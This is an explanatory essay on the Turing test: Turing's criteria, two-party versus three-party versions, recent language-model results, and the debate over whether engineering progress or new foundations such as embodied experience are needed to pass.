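# Passing the Turing test in practice: engineering progress or new foundations?

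## What counts as passing, and what counts as engineering

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a person, the interrogator, tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think. People have disagreed ever since about what it would take to build a machine that passes. Some expected that faster computers, more data and better versions of known methods would be enough within a few decades. Others thought something basic was missing, such as the experience of living a human life or a theory of how language and thought work.

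The machines that now do well at the game are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. They write whole replies by repeating this prediction, and further training on feedback enables them to hold a conversation. Language models have passed five-minute and fifteen-minute tests in which lay interrogators questioned a human and a machine side by side. What this means for the old disagreement depends on which test one has in mind and on the date from which one counts a method as known.

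### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

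This is usually read as a test in which sex plays no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a version in which the hidden partners are a person and a machine, and the interrogator has to say which is the person. Turing called the hidden partners "witnesses", and the word is still used. Taken literally, his wording could also mean that the machine has to pose as a woman, and a few commentators have read it that way. But later in the same article Turing gives the woman's part to a man, which makes little sense if the contest is about imitating women.

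*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) bases its experiments on this reading. The interrogators used a split screen with one conversation on each side. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, they knew that one partner was human and the other an AI.

The interrogator can ask about almost anything but cannot see or hear the witnesses or ask for practical demonstrations, and the machine may lie. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but elsewhere in the article he says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore tested imitation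 from the start, and a machine could lose by performing a task too well.

### The criterion, the prediction and the 1952 remark

Turing left three different statements about success, and later writers have often run them together.

Turing's criterion for passing compares two error rates. He asked whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine plays as when the man does. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40% of the original games, a machine that fools them in 40% of its own games has done as well as the man, and the machine would need only 20% if that were the men's rate. Turing gave no figure for the men, so applying the criterion as written requires running both games. Jones and Bergen instead measured their machines against a fixed mark of 50%.

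Several pages later, Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. When the interrogator must choose between two witnesses, every wrong identification is a win for the machine, so Turing was predicting a *win rate* of at least 30%. The win rate is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator takes the machine for the human. At a 30% win rate, interrogators would still be right more than twice as often as wrong.

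The 30% figure in Turing's article is part of a prediction, not a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges are all adjustable in the test, and that only the prediction fixes them. When a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition, some people confused the two and announced that it had passed the Turing test. At most, it had reached the predicted figure in a very small trial.

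The remaining statement comes from *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a 1952 BBC radio discussion between Turing and colleagues. One of them, the Manchester mathematician Max Newman, supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed and estimated at least 100 years, which means 2052 or later. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this exchange to correct the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000.

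The correction is fair, though the two forecasts do not fit together perfectly. The 1950 game already allowed almost any question, so the phrase "no questions barred" cannot fully explain the difference between them. Either Turing had a higher standard of success or a longer interrogation in mind in 1952, or he had grown more cautious, but the transcript does not show which.

Turing also did not specify how long the game should last or how many games should be played, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. The entry lists three rival ways to score the game: by the figures in Turing's prediction, by whether the machine beats chance, and by comparison with the man-and-woman game. It says that people had claimed a pass for systems including ChatGPT-4, but that no reported test had met Turing's parameters. On the strictest reading, which requires the comparison game, Jones and Bergen's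 study does not meet those parameters either. It does meet what they describe as the most widely accepted version, with three parties, five minutes and lay interrogators.

### Two parties or three

Many experiments use a simpler two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing is partly responsible for this too. In 1950 he compared the game "with the player B omitted" to an oral examination, and in 1952 he described a jury questioning one hidden witness at a time.

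The three-party test is usually harder for the machine, and Jones and Bergen give two reasons. First, the interrogator sees both witnesses and can compare the machine with an actual person, whereas in a two-party test they have to compare it with their idea of how people talk. Second, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human, so a habit of trusting or suspecting everybody can no longer affect the score.

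The habit matters because it can make a two-party score look better than it is. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that interrogators judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and judged the real humans to be human more often than that. The interrogators were therefore detecting some difference, although the 54% alone looks like guessing.

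A rough calculation shows how much such a difference can matter. Suppose each witness's apparent humanness varies from game to game along a bell curve, with the same spread for people and machines but a higher average for people. Suppose also that in two-party games interrogators call real people human 80% of the time (an invented figure) and the machine 54%. The human average is then about 0.74 standard deviations above the machine's. In a three-party game, the interrogator sees both witnesses and picks the one who seems more human. The difference between the two impressions has a spread √2 times as large as that of either one, so the probability of a right choice is Φ(0.74/√2), or about 0.70, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. A machine that passes for human in more than half of its two-party games would therefore win only about 30% of its three-party games.

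The word "usually" is there because the bias can run the other way. Turing recognized in 1952 that jurors afraid of looking foolish might call every witness a machine. Something like this happened in January 2000 at the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots, where jurors took humans for computers ten times and never took a computer for a human. With interrogators that suspicious, a two-party test can be the harder one for the machine, at least if the score is how often they call it human.

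### The versions in order of difficulty

The lowest bar anyone takes seriously is the 30% win rate after five minutes, which a machine can reach even if most interrogators correctly identify it as a machine.

The next criterion is a 50% win rate in a short three-party test with lay interrogators. At that rate, the interrogators do no better than guessing, which is what people ordinarily mean when they say they cannot tell two things apart. Experimenters establish a pass by failing to find a difference, and a small or careless experiment can easily miss one. If a machine wins 6 games out of 20, its win rate is 30%, but pure guessing would give it 6 wins or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result does not rule out guessing by the usual 5% standard. Winning 60 games out of 200 is the same rate, but it does rule out guessing. Inattentive interrogators would also produce a 50% win rate against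 any opponent, so Jones and Bergen ran ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, through the same procedure to check that their interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

The hardest version under discussion is a long expert test, lasting hours, with interrogators who know how machines fail and try to expose one. The best-known example comes from a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. With more time, an interrogator can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, and an expert knows which weaknesses to probe. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology, to future work. A long expert test is stricter than anything Turing asked for, since in 1952 he wanted a jury whose members were not experts on machines. A machine could therefore fail it and still pass the test he described.

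This order is only approximate, because other features of the game also affect the difficulty. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the machine's task becomes easier or harder depending on the age or linguistic ability of the human witness it competes against. Turing's own criterion has no fixed place in the order, because its threshold depends on the skill of the men in the comparison game.

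### Engineering progress and new foundations

Turing required the machine to be a digital computer but put few other limits on how it may work. He wanted to allow for builders who cannot satisfactorily describe how their machine operates, because their method was "largely experimental". A machine developed by trial and error can therefore pass, and so can one that embodies a deep theory of language. This means a pass cannot, by itself, show which side was right about what passing requires. To judge that, one has to look at how the machine was developed.

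In his most careful statement of the problem, Turing asked whether one particular digital computer, given adequate storage, more speed and "an appropriate programme", could play the game satisfactorily. Everyone agrees that storage and speed are matters of engineering. The disagreement is over whether people could write the programme, or get a machine to learn it, with the ideas they already had.

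*Engineering progress* means applying more hardware, data, money and refinement to methods already known at a stated date. *New foundations* means a principle, theory or kind of machine that was unknown at that date and is needed to reach the goal. Both definitions depend on the date. In 1950 nobody knew how to train a very large neural network (a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training) on billions of words of text. If passing depends on some principle behind that technique, that principle was a new foundation relative to 1950. By 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, the technique was established practice, and building a larger model of the same kind was ordinary engineering. The claim that engineering will be enough could therefore be false in 1950 and true in 2020.

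A useful rule is to call a method "known" once somebody has it working in a form that others can copy and improve. Proposing the idea seems insufficient, because an idea for a machine is a long way from a procedure for making it work, and if a sketch were enough, hardly anything would ever count as new. Turing himself had proposed machines made of unorganised neural networks, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so the basic idea was arguably available from the beginning, but under this rule his proposal did not make the method known.

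The phrase "could not be reached" also has to mean could not be reached in practice, with hardware that somebody could build. In principle, a machine could pass a test of fixed length without any theory or learning, by storing a suitable reply to every possible conversation, so no new foundation would ever be strictly necessary. But that much storage could not be built. A text of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 30 symbols can take about 10^1477 forms, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

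With those repairs, both positions can be checked. Someone who holds at a given date that engineering is enough should expect win rates to rise as builders enlarge and refine the methods of that date, and the machine that finally passes to be recognisably developed from them. Most people who held this view also predicted how long it would take, usually a few decades, and they can be right about the methods even if they are wrong about the time. Someone who holds that foundations are missing should expect the known methods to stop improving before a machine passes, however much money and hardware go into them, and should be able to identify the new ingredient when one does pass. That ingredient may have been useful but unnecessary, and the best check is to give the older method the same data and computing power and see whether it still falls short.

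Some versions of the foundations view are more specific, and so easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judged that GPT-3 was not close to passing, partly because it neither perceives nor acts, but left open whether a later model linked to perception and action might succeed. If a model without those links reaches a 50% win rate in a five-minute test, perception and action are not necessary for that version. They might still be necessary for a long expert test, where the interrogator has hours to ask about things that people learn by having a body. A defender of the foundations view can reasonably appeal to this harder test, provided that the original claim was about it.

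## The case that hardware, data and known methods are enough

In his 1950 article, Turing wrote that the problem of getting a machine to play the imitation game is "mainly one of programming". He expected that engineers would also have to improve the machines, but thought they would probably succeed. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, and that the only real support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. He also estimated how big the job was.

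### The size of the program

The estimate assumes that a digital computer is the right kind of machine for the job, and Turing argued that it is. Many machines can be treated as jumping from one definite state to another. Given a complete table of such a machine's behaviour, a digital computer with enough storage and speed can be programmed to follow the table and produce the same outputs. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing applied this to brains. If a brain is a sort of machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. A more complicated brain calls for a larger computer and a longer program, but the basic design can stay the same.

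Turing granted that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. This objection matters little in the imitation game, though, because the machine never has to predict what a particular person would type. Turing had already made a similar point about the differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers. But if an interrogator asked both machines for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

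Turing would be surprised if the game required more storage than the 10^9 binary digits in his prediction, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15, but he inclined to the lower figures and believed that people use only a very small fraction of the total for the higher types of thinking and most of the rest for keeping visual impressions. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 binary digits, and he thought 10^7 quite practicable with the techniques of the day. Reaching 10^9 would take about a hundred times more than that.

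Turing was not very sure of these numbers. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. If he meant the Manchester machine he had described in 1950, a machine a hundred times larger would hold about 1.65 × 10^7 binary digits, roughly a sixtieth of his earlier figure for the game alone. Because he said "at least", the two estimates are consistent, but only barely.

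In 1950, Turing thought computers were probably already fast enough, because their parts that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Comparing one component with one cell overstates the computer's advantage, because the cells of a brain all work at the same time, while a computer of that period carried out its instructions one after another.

That left the writing of the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

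1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

This is very close to the 10^9 he had allowed for storage, so he presumably chose the number of workers to fill the store in the time available. The total depends on them working every day of the year, but 250 working days a year would still give 750 million. It also depends, as Turing noted, on nothing going "into the waste-paper basket".

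A more serious problem is that the sum only counts digits, so it holds only if the sixty workers know which digits to write. Turing recognised this a year later in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which compares programming a computer to behave like a brain with trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer is short of paper, which stands for storage, but a paper shortage is normally only a technical or financial problem. Turing called not knowing what to write a more fundamental difficulty. He said he fully agreed with critics who objected that "we do not at present know how this should be done".

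### The child machine

Even if the sum is right, the job would take 3,000 years of labour without a mistake. Turing wanted a quicker method and proposed that programmers write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience. If the initial state is simple, programmers have to write only that simple part. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed as a first approximation that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

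Turing thought nobody could expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and build another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's design as the hereditary material, changes to the design as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

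Part of the teaching could use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward. Turing saw that this would not be enough, because the information the machine receives this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. By his figures, a teacher who gave one signal every second, day and night, would take almost 32 years to convey 10^9 binary digits. So the machine also needed what he called "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher could give it orders and facts in some language.

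Turing left much of the child machine's design open. It might be as simple as possible, or it might have a complete system of logic built in. Its education might begin with something abstract like chess, or the builders might buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both approaches. He did not regard a body as essential, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other somehow.

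Turing expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. He also expected the machine to tend to pick up human fallibility without special coaching, because learned processes never give completely certain results. This matters for the imitation game, since a programmer writing the adult mind by hand would have to put in every plausible mistake deliberately.

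The child machine greatly reduces the labour, but it does not show that the methods of 1950 were enough, because nobody had made one work properly. Turing had taught an experimental child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. A year later he said that very little research had been done and that nobody yet knew which of the many ideas were important. He was therefore claiming that the right kind of hardware already existed and that experiments would probably turn up a way to program it. If that required a new principle of learning, Turing could be right that such hardware could be programmed to pass the test, and his opponents could still be right that new foundations were needed.

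### Kurzweil's route through the brain

Half a century later, Kurzweil had much better hardware to extrapolate from. In 2002 he bet Kapor that a machine would pass a long expert test by 2029, and he argued for this in four steps in his opening essay.

The case begins with an estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil took 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each and supposed that each connection performs about 200 operations a second, which gives 2 × 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain. He extrapolated the long-running growth of computing power and concluded that machines would reach this speed before 2020. The estimate leaves out anything that happens inside a neuron, so it may well be too low. But if computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil held, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1,000 delays the date by only about ten years. If it doubles every two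 years, the delay is about twenty years.

Kurzweil conceded that software is the harder half of the problem. He proposed solving it by reverse engineering the brain. Scientists would scan and study the brain region by region, work out what each region computes, and write programs that do the same.

Kurzweil used the genome to show that this task was manageable. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 million bytes. Much of that is repetition, and he estimated the useful information at about 23 million bytes. Storing a single byte for each connection in a brain with 10^14 connections would take more than four million times as much space. The genome therefore cannot list the connections. It must contain something more like rules for growing and learning, and the detail must come from elsewhere. This is very close to Turing's comparison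 of a child's brain to a notebook. At Turing's rate of work, his sixty programmers could write 23 million bytes in about eight and a half years.

The last step is to fill in the detail through education. Once the machine had the initial design, it could read much faster than a person. Kapor objected that people get most of what they know from experience, not books. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) considered this Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn from dealing with people and from observing a huge amount of human interaction over the web. He accepted that a machine's history would still differ from a human's and that it would have to invent a human one. Since a fictional history is harder to defend than a real one, he concluded that the machine would have to be more intelligent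 than a person to pass.

The genome step is the weakest part of this argument, because a short design can still be hard to find. Some of the most important equations in physics fit on a postcard, but they took centuries to discover. The genome also needs the machinery of a living cell and a developing body to build a brain, and a programmer who had only the 23 million bytes would still have to find out what that machinery does with them. The argument does refute the pessimistic belief that the initial design must be as complicated as an adult brain and so too large for anyone to write.

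### Whether Kurzweil's case was engineering alone

Kurzweil thought the software methods of 2002 were insufficient. He agreed with Kapor about the limits of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He thought the main strength of human intelligence was pattern recognition, which he said "requires a completely different paradigm" from the logical analysis of rules. He expected the machines that passed the test to differ from the computers of his day by using the brain's massively parallel and self-organising methods. They would combine many subsystems built by different methods, and would possibly use analogue hardware, which he thought was more efficient by several orders of magnitude.

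One can defend Kurzweil's case as engineering up to a point. Programs for pattern recognition already existed in 2002, so the different paradigm was not wholly unknown, and Kurzweil thought researchers had already shown that they could understand some regions of the brain in great detail. But nobody knew how the brain handles conversation or emotion, and his route required finding out. He called the response to emotion the most complex thing people do and made it the primary target of the reverse engineering. If a route depends on discoveries in neuroscience that nobody has made, it depends on new foundations in the sense used here.

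Kurzweil put the discoveries on a schedule. He held that the power of information technologies doubles every year and that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 rate. He gets 140 by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20 + 40 + 80. If the rate grows smoothly, the total is about 101 years, and if each decade is counted at its starting rate, it is 70. Even 70 years of progress is a lot, so his argument could survive the lower figure. The larger difficulty is that no one can work out when a particular breakthrough will arrive from a count of past ones, however fast that count grows. Kurzweil and Kapor therefore agreed more than their bet suggests, since both thought the software of 2002 was inadequate. They disagreed about whether what was missing would be found by 2029.

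Kurzweil could therefore also win the bet even if important parts of his argument were wrong. If a machine passed without anyone having reverse engineered the brain, his date would be right, but the pass would not support his account of how the software would be developed.

### General methods and more data

Others argued for engineering without appealing to the brain. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google argued that people who build language software should stop trying to write elegant theories and use very large collections of text instead. One of them recalled his excitement as a student at having the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million English words. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. The web text was full of fragments and spelling errors, and nobody had marked the parts of speech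 by hand, but the three researchers judged that being a million times larger than the Brown Corpus outweighed these drawbacks.

Halevy and colleagues drew their main evidence from speech recognition and machine translation. The statistical programs for these tasks relied heavily on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. Such a program counts how often each run occurs in its training text and, when choosing between two possible sentences, can prefer the one made of more common runs. Halevy and colleagues reported that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less. They described a similar effect in a program that filled gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

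They also explained why translation had gone better than some apparently easier tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. People translate every day for their own purposes, which leaves a huge stock of examples for a machine to learn from, whereas hardly anyone labels parts of speech unless a researcher pays them. By the same reasoning, conversation should be a favourable case, because people hold a great many written conversations in public.

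However, the article says the trillion-word collection could serve as a complete model for certain tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model ...". Counting n-grams would not extract enough for a Turing test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10^25 possible five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most about 10^12 of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but a new remark will often include a sensible one that is not in the collection. A program that uses only the last few words also has no access to what the interrogator asked two questions earlier.

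Halevy and colleagues advised builders to connect the words people already have, and warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and check. But the neural networks in today's language models learn abstract representations from text. The 2009 article was right that raw text is valuable, but its advice on how to use it was wrong, at least for conversation. Someone who said then that n-grams needed only more data would have been making a clear but mistaken engineering claim.

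*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the most general version of the case. Rich Sutton is a computer scientist best known for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He saw a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps in the short term. Then progress levels off, and a more general method eventually overtakes the program by using far more computation. The general methods he had in mind are search (trying very many possibilities) and learning. They win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers' knowledge of the task grows much more slowly.

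Sutton's best example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, where the program also learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, starting with a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complicated and that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover such things for itself. Turing had left open how much to build into the child machine, and Sutton recommended as little as possible.

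If Sutton is right, those who say that a machine needs a theory of language or thought are asking for work that has repeatedly been a waste of effort. But his lesson supports engineering progress less directly than people often suppose, because it is about which kind of method wins, and each winning method in his list still had to be invented. In his own account of speech recognition, the breakthrough came when computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". His list also includes only general methods that succeeded. To judge how far to trust such methods in a new field, we would need to know how many others failed to improve with more computation, and the essay does not include that count.

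Language models may not even be an example of the lesson. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the question with Sutton in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, and Sutton left it open. He said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also said that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him, because language had "seemed different". His main complaint was that language models mimic people and do not work out for themselves what to do. This may be right as a criticism of a theory of intelligence, but the imitation game only requires a machine to mimic people.

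### What a hardware trend can show

A forecast of cheaper computation predicts how much computation people will be able to afford. If they already have a method that improves with more computation, the forecast can be nearly enough to estimate when a machine will succeed. Once chess programmers had a form of search that played better the further ahead it looked, faster machines meant stronger play, and people could reasonably guess when a machine would beat the champion. When no method works, the same forecast gives no date, because a computer with 2 × 10^16 operations a second and no suitable program cannot converse at all.

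The brain's computing power is not a clear threshold either. Kurzweil counted the whole brain, including the parts that control movement and digestion, while Turing thought playing the game would use only a small fraction of the brain's storage. A program that works differently from a brain might need less than Kurzweil's figure, or much more.

The best reply to the view that new foundations are needed is probably that cheaper hardware helps researchers search for them. Turing planned to develop his child machine through a long series of trials. If the price of computation halves every year, the money that pays for one trial today will pay for about 1,000 in ten years. Some foundations may be missing only because the experiments that would reveal them are too expensive. Cheaper trials make discovery more likely, but we can't infer from the price how many will be enough.

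Better evidence would be a curve showing how a method performs as its builders add data and computation, like the comparison between thousands and millions of photographs. If such a curve for conversation were still rising, it would support the claim that the method needs only more data and computation, at least for some distance beyond the last measurement. Turing had no working method to measure, and Kurzweil extrapolated the power of computers and the pace of invention, not the performance of any program that could hold a conversation.

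## The case that a machine needs human experience

More data can help a machine only if the data contain what it lacks. Turing cited Helen Keller to show that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing. But Keller had a body, and she learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the psychologist Robert French and Mitchell Kapor all held that a machine would need this kind of experience to talk like a person. They gave different reasons, and language models are stronger evidence against some of those reasons than against others.

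### Dreyfus and bodily know-how

Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI researchers were writing programs that applied explicit rules to stored facts. He argued that most of what people do, including most conversation, is skilled activity, and that skilled people do not consult rules. A good cyclist, for example, usually cannot say how she keeps her balance. An observer could try to write rules that fit what she does, but a rule holds only in suitable circumstances, and recognising those circumstances takes judgement. If that judgement also consists of applying rules, it needs further rules about when to apply those, and so on without end.

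Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs. They are always in the middle of doing something that matters to them, so the relevant facts stand out and they can ignore the rest. A computer has no body or needs, so its programmers would have to state in advance what is relevant to what, and they would never finish. Suppose an interrogator mentions that she wore a white dress to a friend's wedding. A person sees the awkwardness at once, whereas a program of the 1970s would need an entry about brides and white dresses, and another for countries where brides wear red.

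Turing had considered a simpler version of the argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. People can consciously follow a rule of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, while laws of behaviour describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour that a computer could reproduce. Dreyfus agreed that a law can describe something that does not follow it as a rule, since a planet stays in its orbit without solving equations. He did not think this helped the AI researchers of his day, because they were writing facts and rules about the everyday world, not physical laws of the brain.

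The regress is a good argument against writing the rules by hand, but it has much less force against a machine that learns from examples, because nobody has to list what is relevant. Dreyfus recognized this in the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, where he discussed neural networks and raised a different difficulty. One can extend any set of examples to new cases in many ways, and he thought a network would extend them as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body.

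On this argument, networks without bodies should generalise in ways that strike people as wrong. Language models have mostly not done so, at least in short text conversations. A language model has no needs, but it learns from sentences that reflect what their writers, who do have needs, found relevant.

### French's survey

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, disagreed with Dreyfus's placing of Turing's game among the "more objective and disembodied areas of human behavior". French doubted that any such areas exist. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would be different for this being, so it would form different associations between ideas. French thought an interrogator could detect the difference with typed questions alone.

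French calls a question *subcognitive* if its usual answer depends on unconscious associations built up by living a human life. His argument has four premises. First, people answer such questions from a large network of associations that they cannot inspect. Second, the network comes from a lifetime in a human body and a particular culture. Third, people from the same culture share enough of it for their average answers to form a stable pattern. Fourth, living that life is practically the only way to acquire the network. It follows that a machine's answers will lie further from the pattern than a human witness's.

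French turned this into a procedure. Before the test, the interrogator writes between fifty and one hundred questions and puts them to a sample of people. She then puts the same questions to both witnesses and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average. She might ask, for example, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. French expected people to find it awful, because it calls up words like "ugly", "thug" and "blob". He thought "Flugly" was quite a good name for a teddy bear, since it suggests "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but a hopeless one for a glamorous film star. The questions can also use ordinary words. French thought people asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places might say 4, because they remember piles of autumn leaves, although no definition of dry leaves mentions hiding.

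He kept the list short to fit the five minutes in Turing's prediction. Even so, at five seconds per rating, a human witness would need more than four minutes for 50 ratings and more than eight for 100.

Another of his tests relies on reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and the interrogator could measure many such effects in advance and compare both witnesses with the results. The test suits the imitation game badly, because an ordinary exchange of typed messages would hide effects that last a small fraction of a second, and a machine that can choose when to reply could imitate them if it had the measurements.

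French thought a machine could be intelligent and still fail the Turing test. He compared the test to a test of flight that only seagulls can pass, which helicopters and hummingbirds would fail. He thought a machine that could fall off bicycles and taste strawberries was possible in theory, but assumed nobody would build one in the foreseeable future.

French also foresaw that builders might run their own surveys and program in the answers. He replied that the number of possible invented words is virtually infinite, so no stored list could cover them. That is a good reply to a stored list, but it does not apply to a method that works out new answers from old ones. If such a method exists, the fourth premise fails. French nevertheless grew more confident. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he held that no computer without human experience could pass a rigorous test, and that the right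 questions could reveal even physical differences between the witnesses.

### Kapor and the knowledge that nobody writes down

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued more specifically against Kurzweil's plan to educate a machine by having it read. Kapor accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on a school examination or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. He thought the Turing test was much harder because the interrogator can raise anything within human experience. People constantly draw on their bodies, senses and feelings in conversation. Most of what they know in this way is tacit knowledge, learned by doing and living and "never written down". Kapor argued that a machine that learns from books would therefore miss it, and that a clever interrogator would expose the machine by asking about it. He expected such a machine to resemble a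 savant, with enormous learning and obvious gaps.

He also doubted that copying the brain's circuits would be enough, because hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought. Kurzweil answered that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. He may well be right, but a simple system can still have large effects, so his answer does not quite settle the matter.

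The weak point in Kapor's argument is the assumption that knowledge people have not stated in writing is absent from their writing. Few English speakers could state the rule that makes them say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", yet almost everything they write follows it. A reader with enough pages could work out the rule even if it was not stated on any of them. Tacit knowledge will be missing from text only if it has no regular effect on how people write.

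### Whether text carries the traces

Kurzweil granted Kapor's premise that experience is necessary when he promised that machines would have bodies and learn from people. The more radical reply is that a machine does not need its own experience, because text already contains traces of human experience.

This reply has a particular advantage in the imitation game, where the interrogator sees only typed words. A lifetime of experience can help the human witness only by affecting what the witness types, and other people's experience has had the same kind of effect on the text from which the machine learns. French, for example, pointed out that the ideas involved in baking a cake, such as breaking eggs and setting the oven, are linked in the order in which people meet them. He thought it very implausible that anyone could program in all such links, but a machine could learn these ones from the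 many recipes that give the steps in order.

This reply holds only as far as the text covers human experience, though. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in a commentary on Turing's article, asked whether a machine could anticipate every detailed question about sensory and practical experience "purely verbally in advance". He also asked how a pen pal who could only exchange messages would know whether the moon was visible tonight. The moon question is easier, since a machine can look up the time of moonrise and the weather. The details of experience are harder, because people have no reason to write about many of them. Harnad's standard was also much stricter than a five-minute test, since he wanted the machine to be indistinguishable from a person, to anyone, for a lifetime. His later article *Language writ large* considers how language models do so well without senses, and suggests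 that constraints inherent in human language at a very large scale might explain part of it.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, had already tried to answer French's questions from text. His program, PMI-IR, used a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages and measured how often two words appear close together. As "Flugly" hardly appears on the web, he searched for any capitalised word beginning with "Flu":

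- Near "actress", on pages that also contained "glamorous", the search found 1 page out of 12,216.
- Near "accountant", on pages that also contained "movie", it found 4 out of 21,682.
- Near "bear", on pages that also contained "teddy", it found 421 out of 508,833.

Turney converted these proportions to a ten-point scale using a rule he had fixed beforehand. The program rated "Flugly" 1 as a name for a film star, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for a teddy bear, the order French had predicted. However, the lowest rating depends on a single page, and the search did not distinguish "Flugly" from "Fluffy", which probably explains much of the teddy bear's high rating.

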